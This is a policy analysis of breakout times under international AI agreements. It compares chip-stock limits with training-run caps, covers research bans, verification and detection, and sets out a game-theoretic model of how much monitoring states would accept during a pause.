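Whether a limit slows algorithmic progress depends on how much it restricts experiments, and the two limits restrict them very differently. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, a party with a million chips could in theory complete 12,600 maximum-size runs a year, but it could not legally run a larger one. A party limited to 10,000 chips could complete 126 runs of that size a year. It could also run experiments ten times larger, but each would occupy all its chips for a month. These figures are illustrative and assume the usual chip speed, with every chip working on experiments.

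Experiments appear to take up most of a leading developer's research computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, the half of OpenAI's computing that went to research averaged about 450,000 H100-equivalents during 2025. At the usual speed, these chips could perform 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A final training run the size of Grok 4's would use about 9 percent of that total, and three would leave nearly three quarters for experiments and other training. This is only a rough guide, because chips probably achieve lower utilisation in small experiments and OpenAI's final runs may be larger than xAI's was.

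A party with 10,000 chips would have about a forty-fifth of that research capacity. It could run experiments on its idle chips while it waited, but it probably could not match the pace of a whole industry. If it managed only a 1.5-fold yearly gain, waiting would cut its total time from 48 months to 44. The 27-month figure therefore applies better to a party that can use other people's advances than to one that works alone.

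Small experiments can nevertheless produce much of the algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers had produced around half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight chips can do that much computation in under four days. Unless another rule forbade the research, work of this size would still be possible under a severe stock limit or the draft agreement's 16-chip allowance.

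It is unclear how much a chip shortage would slow the field as a whole. Scher writes that how much computing constrains frontier research is not publicly established, and that studies of the question disagree. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one commenter favoured having governments heavily restrict the supply of chips while letting research continue. The commenter thought the resulting slowdown could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That is a guess, but it fits the evidence on scale better than it fits the evidence on small experiments.

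### Restricting the research itself

An agreement could instead forbid research that advances frontier AI, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does. Scher expects criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment to reduce effort on such research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If the continuous rate of progress fell in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10 percent would reduce the yearly gain from threefold to about 12 percent. After three years, 10,000 chips would then need about 1,040 days to reach the smaller target, compared with 54 days without the ban. Progress would probably fall less than effort, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first.

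Such a ban would preserve far more breakout time under a stock limit than under a cap. For the party with a million chips, it would preserve less than ten days of computing time over three years, and the fixed delay would still make up most of the breakout time. But the ban would also keep the target run from shrinking to the size of the cap.

Verifying a research ban is much harder than counting chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures and judges whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective against secret projects. One model for a whistleblower program is that of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, he prefers automated checks of their code and of what their models are doing, which could alert a human inspector only when they found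 something suspicious.

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, which is a manageable number to monitor. Scher and colleagues propose tracking where these researchers work, and cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment. Such monitoring would be much less useful if AI systems came to do most of the research.

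Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem because researchers could use them to test ideas secretly. The draft's check for new methods in monitored training runs would stop a secret team from applying a better method at scale while its country remained in the agreement. But once the country withdrew, it could use that method on all its declared chips. Analysts who assume that a research ban has held should therefore also calculate breakout time for a party that has kept several years of progress secret.

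Open publication gives every potential violator the same shorter target run. Secrecy slows most of them, because they depend on other people's work, but it makes the breakout time of the best-informed party much harder for others to estimate. A commenter in the Plan A discussion wanted penalties for passing on new findings, arguing that the field had advanced mainly because researchers gave away their discoveries, including the transformer, which Google published. Someone replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another commenter asked how a deal could remain stable if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a far more efficient method that each could run in secret.

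Scher is unsure how easily governments could verify a research ban. Until they have tried, it is safer to set a chip-stock limit on the assumption that methods will keep improving roughly threefold a year.

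## Adjusting the estimate for saved models, know-how and AI researchers

The target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP covers all the computation for training a model like Grok 4 from scratch. A party that already has a strong model can start from its saved weights and do only the remaining training. If it starts from a pre-trained model of the right size, it needs only post-training, and the estimates so far may overstate its computing time by a factor of ten or more.

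### What post-training costs

Few developers disclose how much computation post-training takes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list this figure among the data they would like AI companies to publish.

Disclosed figures for post-training's share of training compute vary widely. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts post-training at 5,000 chip-hours out of 2.79 million, or 0.2 percent. Its reasoning model R1 started from the same pre-trained weights, and DeepSeek later reported that the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of the combined total. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", which suggests a share of around half. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a typical figure, but post-training is clearly no longer a negligible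 share of training compute.

The next table shows the example's results for several shares. This illustration assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, no new chips, every chip on one run and a fixed delay of 60 days.

| Share of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP still to do | 10,000 chips: computing time | 10,000 chips: breakout time | 1,000,000 chips: computing time | 1,000,000 chips: breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
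| All | 1,450 days | 1,510 days | 14.5 days | 75 days |
| Half | 720 days | 780 days | 7 days | 67 days |
| A tenth | 145 days | 205 days | 1.4 days | 61 days |
| A twentieth | 72 days | 132 days | 17 hours | 61 days |

If only a tenth of the computation remains, a party held to 10,000 chips by a stock limit breaks out more than three and a half years sooner, while a party with a million chips under a training-run cap breaks out only two weeks sooner. The second party's 60 days of fixed delay may not shrink, because post-training includes rounds of reinforcement learning that must run one after another. Deliveries of new chips weaken the stock limit further. With 20,000 chips arriving each month, the party that starts with 10,000 needs 53 days of computing for a tenth of the run, compared with 195 for all of it.

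These savings depend on how much compute went into training the saved model. Only a tenth of the target remains if the model was trained with about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained lawfully under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has used 0.2 percent of the target, so it saves almost nothing. Under a low cap, the danger comes from models that predate the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep running these models, while some other proposals would require their destruction. Under a stock limit with no cap, a party could also train a suitable model lawfully, although this would take about three and a half years with 10,000 chips.

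Saved weights help less when the target is much larger than anything the party has trained. Training a model the size of Grok 4 takes only a tenth of the computation in a 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. Even if all that computation carried over, a million chips would still need 130 days instead of 145. Often it would not, because developers usually train a larger model from scratch. The adjustment therefore depends on whether the prohibited model is an improved version of an existing one or needs a larger base model. If a few more weeks of reinforcement learning could give an existing model a dangerous capability, the remaining computation might be well below a tenth.

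### How far behind the trailing states are

A party may have enough chips and still lack the methods, data or staff to use them well. China, the main example, has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which could in theory complete a run the size of Grok 4's in five days. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

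ChinaTalk estimates the current gap at six to seven months and argues that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow the leader's work. The longer figure draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing as Chinese ones. That advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capabilities have risen with computing in the past. The institute estimates that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

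ChinaTalk notes that, besides distilling leading models, trailing developers can copy efficiency gains that others have shown to work, buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of their original price, and learn from published research or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk's author therefore suspects that following the leaders is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. The author also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than the gap between release dates, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

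Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that it can help a developer catch up much faster, but that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed had very mixed effects. In one of them, according to ChinaTalk, the Chinese company MiniMax had roughly 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude, mostly to improve its own model's coding. American companies have since begun hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find workarounds. A trailing developer can also learn from a model's edits to a customer's files, which remain visible.

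### What a lag implies for breakout time

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post, distinguishes between the time since the leader was at the follower's present level and the time the follower will need to reach the leader's. Most published gaps measure the first, but breakout time depends on the second, so a state that trails by seven months could take more or less than seven months to break out.

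It is better to convert the benefit of following others into computation than to add the 13 months to a computing time. The Institute for Progress derived the 13 months from the shortage of chips, so adding them would count that shortage twice. If a 16-fold advantage corresponds to 13 months, and each month requires the same proportional increase in computation, then 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold advantage. A party that could not follow anyone would then need about four times as much computation for the same result.

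| Party (illustrative) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, able to follow | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, unable to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million chips | 5 days | 21 days |
| 10,000 chips | 4 years | 16 years |

The table uses the usual chip speed and omits the fixed delay. Even a fourfold penalty would add only a couple of weeks of computing for a party with millions of chips, so the time it needs to learn the methods is likely to matter more. But the penalty could prevent a party under a strict stock limit from reaching the target before its chips wear out.

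Missing know-how could add even more time if a newcomer also has to repeat experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs. The other 90 percent went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a released model. A newcomer that had to repeat all of this would need about ten times the computing of the target run, which would take 145 days on a million chips instead of 14.5. This is an extreme case, because a newcomer can skip many of the ideas that failed. A former leader that keeps its code, notes and staff along with its weights avoids most of the extra time.

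Much of the missing knowledge is easy to obtain. Epoch AI says it is likely to spread through gossip, staff who change employers and reconstruction from public information, and notes that knowing something is possible prompts others to try it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Seven months is a reasonable first guess for how long a competent team needs to learn a known method, although a single case is weak evidence.

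Trailing parties can also start from someone else's weights. According to Epoch AI, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a view among people in the field that Chinese companies keep up by taking DeepSeek's open model and closing the remaining gap with post-training. The account is anecdotal, but a party could still use this route after withdrawal. Foreign companies could cut off a violator's access to their online services within hours, but the violator would keep any model it had already downloaded.

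Following others helps a trailing state only until it reaches the frontier, which the training-run caps hold in place. The historical seven-month lag is therefore a poor guide to how fast that state could overtake everyone else.

### How much progress would leak

If an agreement lets supervised research continue, violators may learn from that research too. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under three levels of openness. At the most open level, the public can see nearly all the code and methods, while the weights and much of the training data stay in secure data centres. At the middle level, researchers work inside a secure site, and only approved reports, finished weights and the researchers may leave. The strictest level keeps researchers and auditors on site and lets almost no information out.

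The table gives the project's estimates, and the last column illustrates their effect on a covert project with 10,000 chips after three years. The assumptions are that the supervised research triples efficiency each year, that the percentage leaked is a share of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and that the covert project discovers nothing itself and has no saved model, no new chips and no fixed delay.

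| Level of openness | Algorithmic progress leaked | All progress leaked | Computing time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | 67% | 38% | 159 days |
| Secure site with approved reports | 47% | 24% | 307 days |
| Closed site | 14% | 7% | 912 days |

The second column of estimates also counts stolen weights and assumes that half of progress comes from methods and data and half from training computation. All these percentages are judgements. The project's members call their figures for algorithms very rough and say they are not security experts. They still prefer public research because it would let outsiders check whether the safety rules are sound, and they hope to limit leaks mainly by slowing the discovery of new methods.

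If the estimates are even roughly right, secrecy would add about two years of warning against a covert project with 10,000 chips, but only about a week against a party that openly withdrew with a million chips. Secrecy at the supervised sites would also do little to stop a government whose own researchers already knew the methods.

### Whether each advance shortens the next

Developers can use capable models to help build the next ones, so the last steps to a prohibited model may be the quickest. How much this shortens breakout time depends on how much AI already speeds up research.

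Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the share as 1 percent in March, so almost all the growth took place in five months. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

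The measure is obviously weakened by Claude rating its own involvement. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found fault with Anthropic's earlier evidence. It found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

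AI could do a quarter of the work and hardly speed up progress if researchers still had to wait for the same experiments to finish, so even an accurate count of tasks would not measure speed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A smaller speedup is still possible, and it could shorten a breakout by months.

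Cunningham and colleagues examine how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On past trends, raising a model by one point takes roughly 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. Each added point must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating. They estimate from engineers' reported speedups that each point has made research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared.

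On these figures, AI offsets about three fifths of the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find. It speeds up progress but cannot keep it accelerating on its own. However, the gain per point appears to be rising, and much of the evidence is people's own estimates of how much faster they work. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

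*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which feedback can pass the self-amplifying point before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without passing it. The absence of a doubling so far is therefore weak evidence about the next two years.

Feedback below the threshold still makes saved models more valuable. The best open models have recently been eight points behind the best closed ones on the Epoch index. As an illustration, if each point makes research 9 percent more productive, a team with the best closed model is about twice as productive as one with the best open model. At 15 percent per point, it is about three times as productive. Two parties with the same chips and the same target could therefore have different breakout times because one has a better model to assist its research.

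### Chips for AI researchers

AI researchers need chips both to run and to carry out the experiments they design. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend it describes could lead to a system that develops its own successor, but only "given enough compute". OpenAI says computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Its human researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, after adopting its coding agent more widely, but the company had also acquired many more chips.

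No one knows how far extra AI labour can make up for scarce chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses this question. Cunningham and colleagues describe the available estimates as inconclusive and have no figure for what companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could now be anything up to 100 percent.

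A rough calculation shows how differently the two limits affect this source of speed. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August. If one H100-equivalent could run ten such agents (an illustrative figure), they would need 3,000 chips, which is 0.3 percent of a million-chip stock but 30 percent of a 10,000-chip stock. If each agent needed its own chip, they would take up 3 percent of the larger stock and would not fit in the smaller one.

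If the party with 10,000 chips used 3,000 of them for agents, the full target run would take about 2,070 days instead of 1,450. To shorten the run overall, the agents would have to reduce the computation it requires by more than 30 percent, which is about four months' progress if that requirement falls threefold each year. They might manage this, but they would have few chips left for testing their ideas.

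A stock limit protects much better against progress by a party's own AI researchers than against progress that researchers elsewhere keep publishing. Suppose AI researchers around the world doubled the continuous rate of algorithmic progress, so that methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold. If the party with 10,000 chips could use their discoveries, it could reach the full target in 17 months instead of 27 under the waiting rule described earlier.

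A training-run cap barely restricts AI researchers. Unless the agreement also bans the research, a party can run as many agents as its chips allow, have them prepare for a larger run, and test their ideas in experiments below the cap. Once the party withdraws with a million chips, the agents can do little to shorten the two weeks of computing, so they mainly shorten the fixed delay of 60 days. If 42 of those days are reinforcement learning that must run in sequence, and agents halve the other 18, breakout time falls from 75 days to 66. Most of the agents' help would come earlier, while the party was still complying and their work looked like ordinary research.

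## Comparing breakout time with detection and response times

A breakout time is long enough if other parties can notice the violation and act before it succeeds:

Detection time + response time < breakout time

Detection time runs from the party's decision to leave until other governments are convinced that it has broken the agreement. Response time runs from then until their action takes effect, whether they stop the violator or restart their own development. American negotiators considered both times when they chose one year as the target breakout time for Iran.

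The response window is the time in which other parties can still act effectively against a breakout. It closes before the breakout is complete because a response takes time. If breakout takes 75 days and a response takes 30, other governments have 45 days to detect the violation.

The next table illustrates the window for three stocks of chips. It assumes the usual chip speed, a target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a fixed delay of 60 days, with all chips used on a single run and no new chips added.

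| H100-equivalents in the run | Breakout time | Window if a response takes 30 days | Window if a response takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 75 days | 45 days | None |
| 100,000 | 205 days | 175 days | 25 days |
| 10,000 | 1,510 days | 1,480 days | 1,330 days |

After an open withdrawal, detection takes no time, so only the response has to be faster than the breakout. A party with a million chips that leaves a training-run cap gives the others 75 days, which is enough for a 30-day response but not for a 180-day one. A party with 10,000 chips that leaves a stock limit gives them about four years. Both figures assume that the party announces its decision the day it makes it. If the party with a million chips has prepared in secret, the others have only the 14.5 days of computing in which to respond, so even a 30-day response comes too late.

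A secret violation usually takes longer, but detecting it can take up much of the extra time. With 100,000 hidden chips, which is within the range of the earlier estimates, a party would need 205 days. Other governments would have to discover the project within 175 days if they could respond in 30 days, and within 25 days if they needed 180 days to respond.

### How soon others would notice

Research on verification has focused more on whether inspectors could find a violation than on how long that would take. Analysts therefore have to infer detection times from what inspectors could observe with each method.

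*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A single site with 100,000 chips would draw about ten times that much power, so others might well notice it during construction. A site with 10,000 chips could escape satellites, but it would need four years to reach the target, which leaves time for other kinds of evidence to appear.

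Better algorithms remove much of this protection. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 10,000 chips need only 54 days of computing after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten find the same weakness more generally. They divide enforcement into controlling the use of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as violations need less computation.

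Public records already show much more about who owns chips than about where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but its search for large data centres found the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total. Governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better.

Declared chips need a different kind of check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system of accounts in which each data centre records what its chips have done. Inspectors test the records and confirm that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. The two kinds of limit require different schedules for these checks. A million chips would reach the target in 14.5 days, so a monthly check could come after the run had finished. With 10,000 chips, a yearly check would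 still leave years to respond.

Most of this system doesn't exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Until then, governments would depend heavily on satellites and spying, which can show how many data centres a rival is building but can't reliably show what the chips inside are computing. That suggests a chip-stock limit would be easier to police at first than a training-run cap, although inspectors could start counting chips immediately under either rule.

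The verification methods available soonest rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other layers use security features in the chips or in devices attached to them, and states could probably get around these until the technology improves. Baker and colleagues also note that governments can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That could make detection considerably faster, because governments would not have to wait for proof of the training run itself.

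Even with good evidence, governments need time to decide how to respond. In 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence and strategy publication, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. For AI, the article proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what will follow, which would shorten the response time by settling some of the arguments beforehand.

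### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Detection that is fast enough when an agreement begins can later become too slow, even if every party complies. In Gan's model, for example, the leader and a follower six months behind both stop capability research and continue safety research, but their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles only once a year.

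If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's more advanced work. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the frozen leader and must rely on its own research to close the rest. At the same capability and date, that research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed, so closing a six-month gap takes 12 months.

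The calculation is simple if the follower's own research moves at a constant speed:

Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day the leader stops. If u is 3.92 and δ is 0.133, the result is 12 months.

After a year of compliance, the capability gap is the same but the follower's research capacity has doubled, which halves u. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months, falling to 5.1 months after two years. The full model, in which progress accelerates, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months. Catch-up time falls by less than half each year because extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not diffusion.

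Because breakout time shrinks during the pause, a fixed standard for detection would eventually fail without anyone noticing. Inspectors who promised to find a violation within ten months would be in time at the start of the pause but more than a month too late a year later.

### How much monitoring the countries will pay for

Gan then asks whether both countries would choose to join and keep the agreement. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. If both pause or both develop, each has half the control, worth 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country develops, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

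| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A party gains more from an undetected breakout than from a mutual pause, so the agreement needs monitoring. If inspectors discover the violation in time, the rival restarts and the violator's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2.

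Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a violation, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The violator escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−m × w). Compliance pays at least as much as cheating when:

e^(−m × w) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, so a window half as long needs twice as much monitoring. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions, which Gan calls the critical window, is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

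| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter a breakout would leave each country with a payoff below the 1.0 it gets from racing, so both would prefer no agreement.

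This is a weaker standard than the test at the start of this section. At the beginning of the pause, the required monitoring would take an average of 31 months to detect a violation that needs only 12 months to succeed. Inspectors would catch it in time in only 32 percent of cases, which is just enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that wanted to prevent breakouts, not just deter them, would need much more monitoring. Holding the chance of success to 10 percent would require a detection rate of 0.19 per month, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

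The date also moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
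| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |

Faster computing growth shortens the agreement by eight months, as does a two-month delay in restarting. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, although it doesn't slow the follower. If monitoring costs half as much, the example ends at month 31.8 only because too little of the planned 36-month pause then remains for a breakout to succeed.

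### What makes a lead decisive

In these examples, a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier, but this may gain the follower very little. If the follower resumes at the start of the 36-month pause and the leader waits until the scheduled end, the follower overtakes the leader. It then has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then to gain something the leader cannot reverse.

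Between rivals with equal capability and computing, the violator takes the lead at once, so no amount of monitoring could stop it in time. Gan therefore also uses the measure described earlier, which treats a lead as decisive once it equals the first Δ months of full-speed progress. If the violation begins d months into the pause, the response window is:

Window = (1 ÷ γ) × ln(1 + (e^(γ × Δ) − 1) × e^(−γ × d))

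The growth rate of research capacity, γ, is ln(2) ÷ 12 per month when capacity doubles every year. If a 12-month lead is decisive, the formula becomes:

Window = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d ÷ 12))

The window is 12 × log₂(2), or 12 months, at the start. It falls to 12 × log₂(1.5), or 7.02 months, after one year and to 12 × log₂(1.25), or 3.86 months, after two. It shrinks faster than the follower's catch-up time in the main example because equal rivals rely entirely on their own research, all of which speeds up as chips accumulate.

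Cooperation then lasts until month 12.4. If a nine-month lead is enough, cooperation ends at month 5.7. If the violator must complete the full 18 months of development, it lasts until month 22.8. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement can't begin, because the window is already below 6.89 months on the first day.

As growth in computing approaches zero, so does γ. The term e^(γ × Δ) − 1 then approaches γ × Δ, and the window approaches Δ for every value of d. The window therefore stays at 12 months for as long as the pause lasts. The next table illustrates the formula at other growth rates. It keeps the model's assumption that research capacity grows half as fast as computing, and each row uses its growth rate to calculate the 12 months of progress.

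| Computing doubles every | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months | 4.8 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | 8.2 months | 5.4 months |
| Never | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

At the recent pace of chip sales, which double every nine months, the window would still fall by more than half in two years.

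The last row suggests that a chip-stock limit could stop breakout time from shrinking, but this is an inference, because Gan treats computing as growing by itself and does not model a mutual limit on stocks. The inference also requires that the limit hold total computing constant, including hidden chips, and that algorithms not improve. If algorithms keep improving and a violator can use them, its research speeds up even when its chip stock doesn't grow.

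War on the Rocks argues that if the first country to pull ahead can stay ahead permanently, the country most likely to win has little reason to accept monitoring. If a small lead soon disappears, both countries gain from a system that warns each about the other's training runs.

### How far to trust the dates

The model supports the direction of change better than it supports any particular month. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The game's probabilities and monitoring cost are also illustrative. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The leader's 12-month window is another assumption, and if it shrinks as computing grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

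The monitoring cost leaves out the loss of secrecy, which governments would probably care about more than money. War on the Rocks explains that inspectors who check a training cluster could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. In the model, a higher monitoring cost lengthens the critical window and ends cooperation sooner. Supporters of Plan A expect the equipment itself to be cheap. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would cost less than $10 billion initially and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

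The game also assumes that governments think a race is much safer than the rest of the model implies. The payoffs use a 40 percent chance that a race leads to catastrophe, but in the model's simulations this happens 80 percent of the time. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible and monitoring doesn't deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4.

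### Whether the responder can restart

A government that discovers a violation can try to stop it or can resume its own development. Resuming development requires chips, engineers and data, so the agreement's limits affect the responder as much as the violator.

The first case is a training-run cap with two rivals that each hold a million H100-equivalents, under the assumptions of the first table. One rival withdraws openly and begins preparing that day. The other takes 14 days to decide, then does the same. The violator finishes on day 75 and the responder on day 89, a lead of 14 days. If the violator completed its preparations in secret before withdrawing, it finishes on day 15 and leads by 74 days. A responder that had kept its own team, data and software ready could cut the lead back to 14 days.

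Large chip stocks may deter a breakout because a country gains little by leaving the agreement if its rival can match it two weeks later, unless a two-week lead is decisive. It might be in Forethought's extrapolation, in which accumulated chips shorten an intelligence explosion to about two weeks by 2033. The threat of a race that both countries want to avoid is also part of the deterrent.

If a stock limit holds each rival to 10,000 chips, the lead is still 14 or 74 days because both sides slow down equally, but it matters much less. When the violator finishes after about four years of computing, a responder that began 74 days later has already done 95 percent of the run. In the fast race, the responder would not have started computing by the time the violator finished. The slow race also leaves years for sanctions, negotiation or cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

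Other advantages become more dangerous when declared stocks are small. The next table, also illustrative, shows the effect of each of the violator's advantages separately. It includes only computing time, and the last two rows assume that both countries start on the same day.

| Violator's advantage | Lead with 1,000,000 declared chips each | Responder's run still to do | Lead with 10,000 declared chips each | Responder's run still to do |
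|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts 74 days earlier | 74 days | 100% | 74 days | 5% |
| Has already computed half the run | 7 days | 50% | 720 days | 50% |
| Has 100,000 hidden chips | 1 day | 9% | 3.6 years | 91% |

A slower race helps the responder if the responder's only disadvantage is a late start. It doesn't help against a violator that has saved a suitable model, or that has lawfully completed much of the target run under a stock limit with no training-run cap. Each percentage point of the run already completed saves the violator about 14 days with 10,000 chips, compared with about three and a half hours with a million.

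Hidden chips cancel more of the benefit. Restarting with 10,000 declared chips would be pointless unless the responder could get more. If it received 20,000 a month from the first day, it would finish in 195 days, about two months after the violator. Under a low stock limit, a country's ability to respond therefore depends less on the chips it holds than on whether the factories and their suppliers support it.

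Plan A tries to combine large chip stocks during the agreement with a slow race afterwards. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal failed, each country could destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal began. It could use kill switches it controlled, or attack new data centres that the rival had built in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also supports growing stocks only if such measures are prepared in advance.

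In the earlier example of growth under a cap, breakout time for a target of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP falls from 205 days to 69 days as a party's stock grows from 1 million to 16 million chips. Destroying the added chips would restore the breakout time to 205 days if algorithms had not improved.

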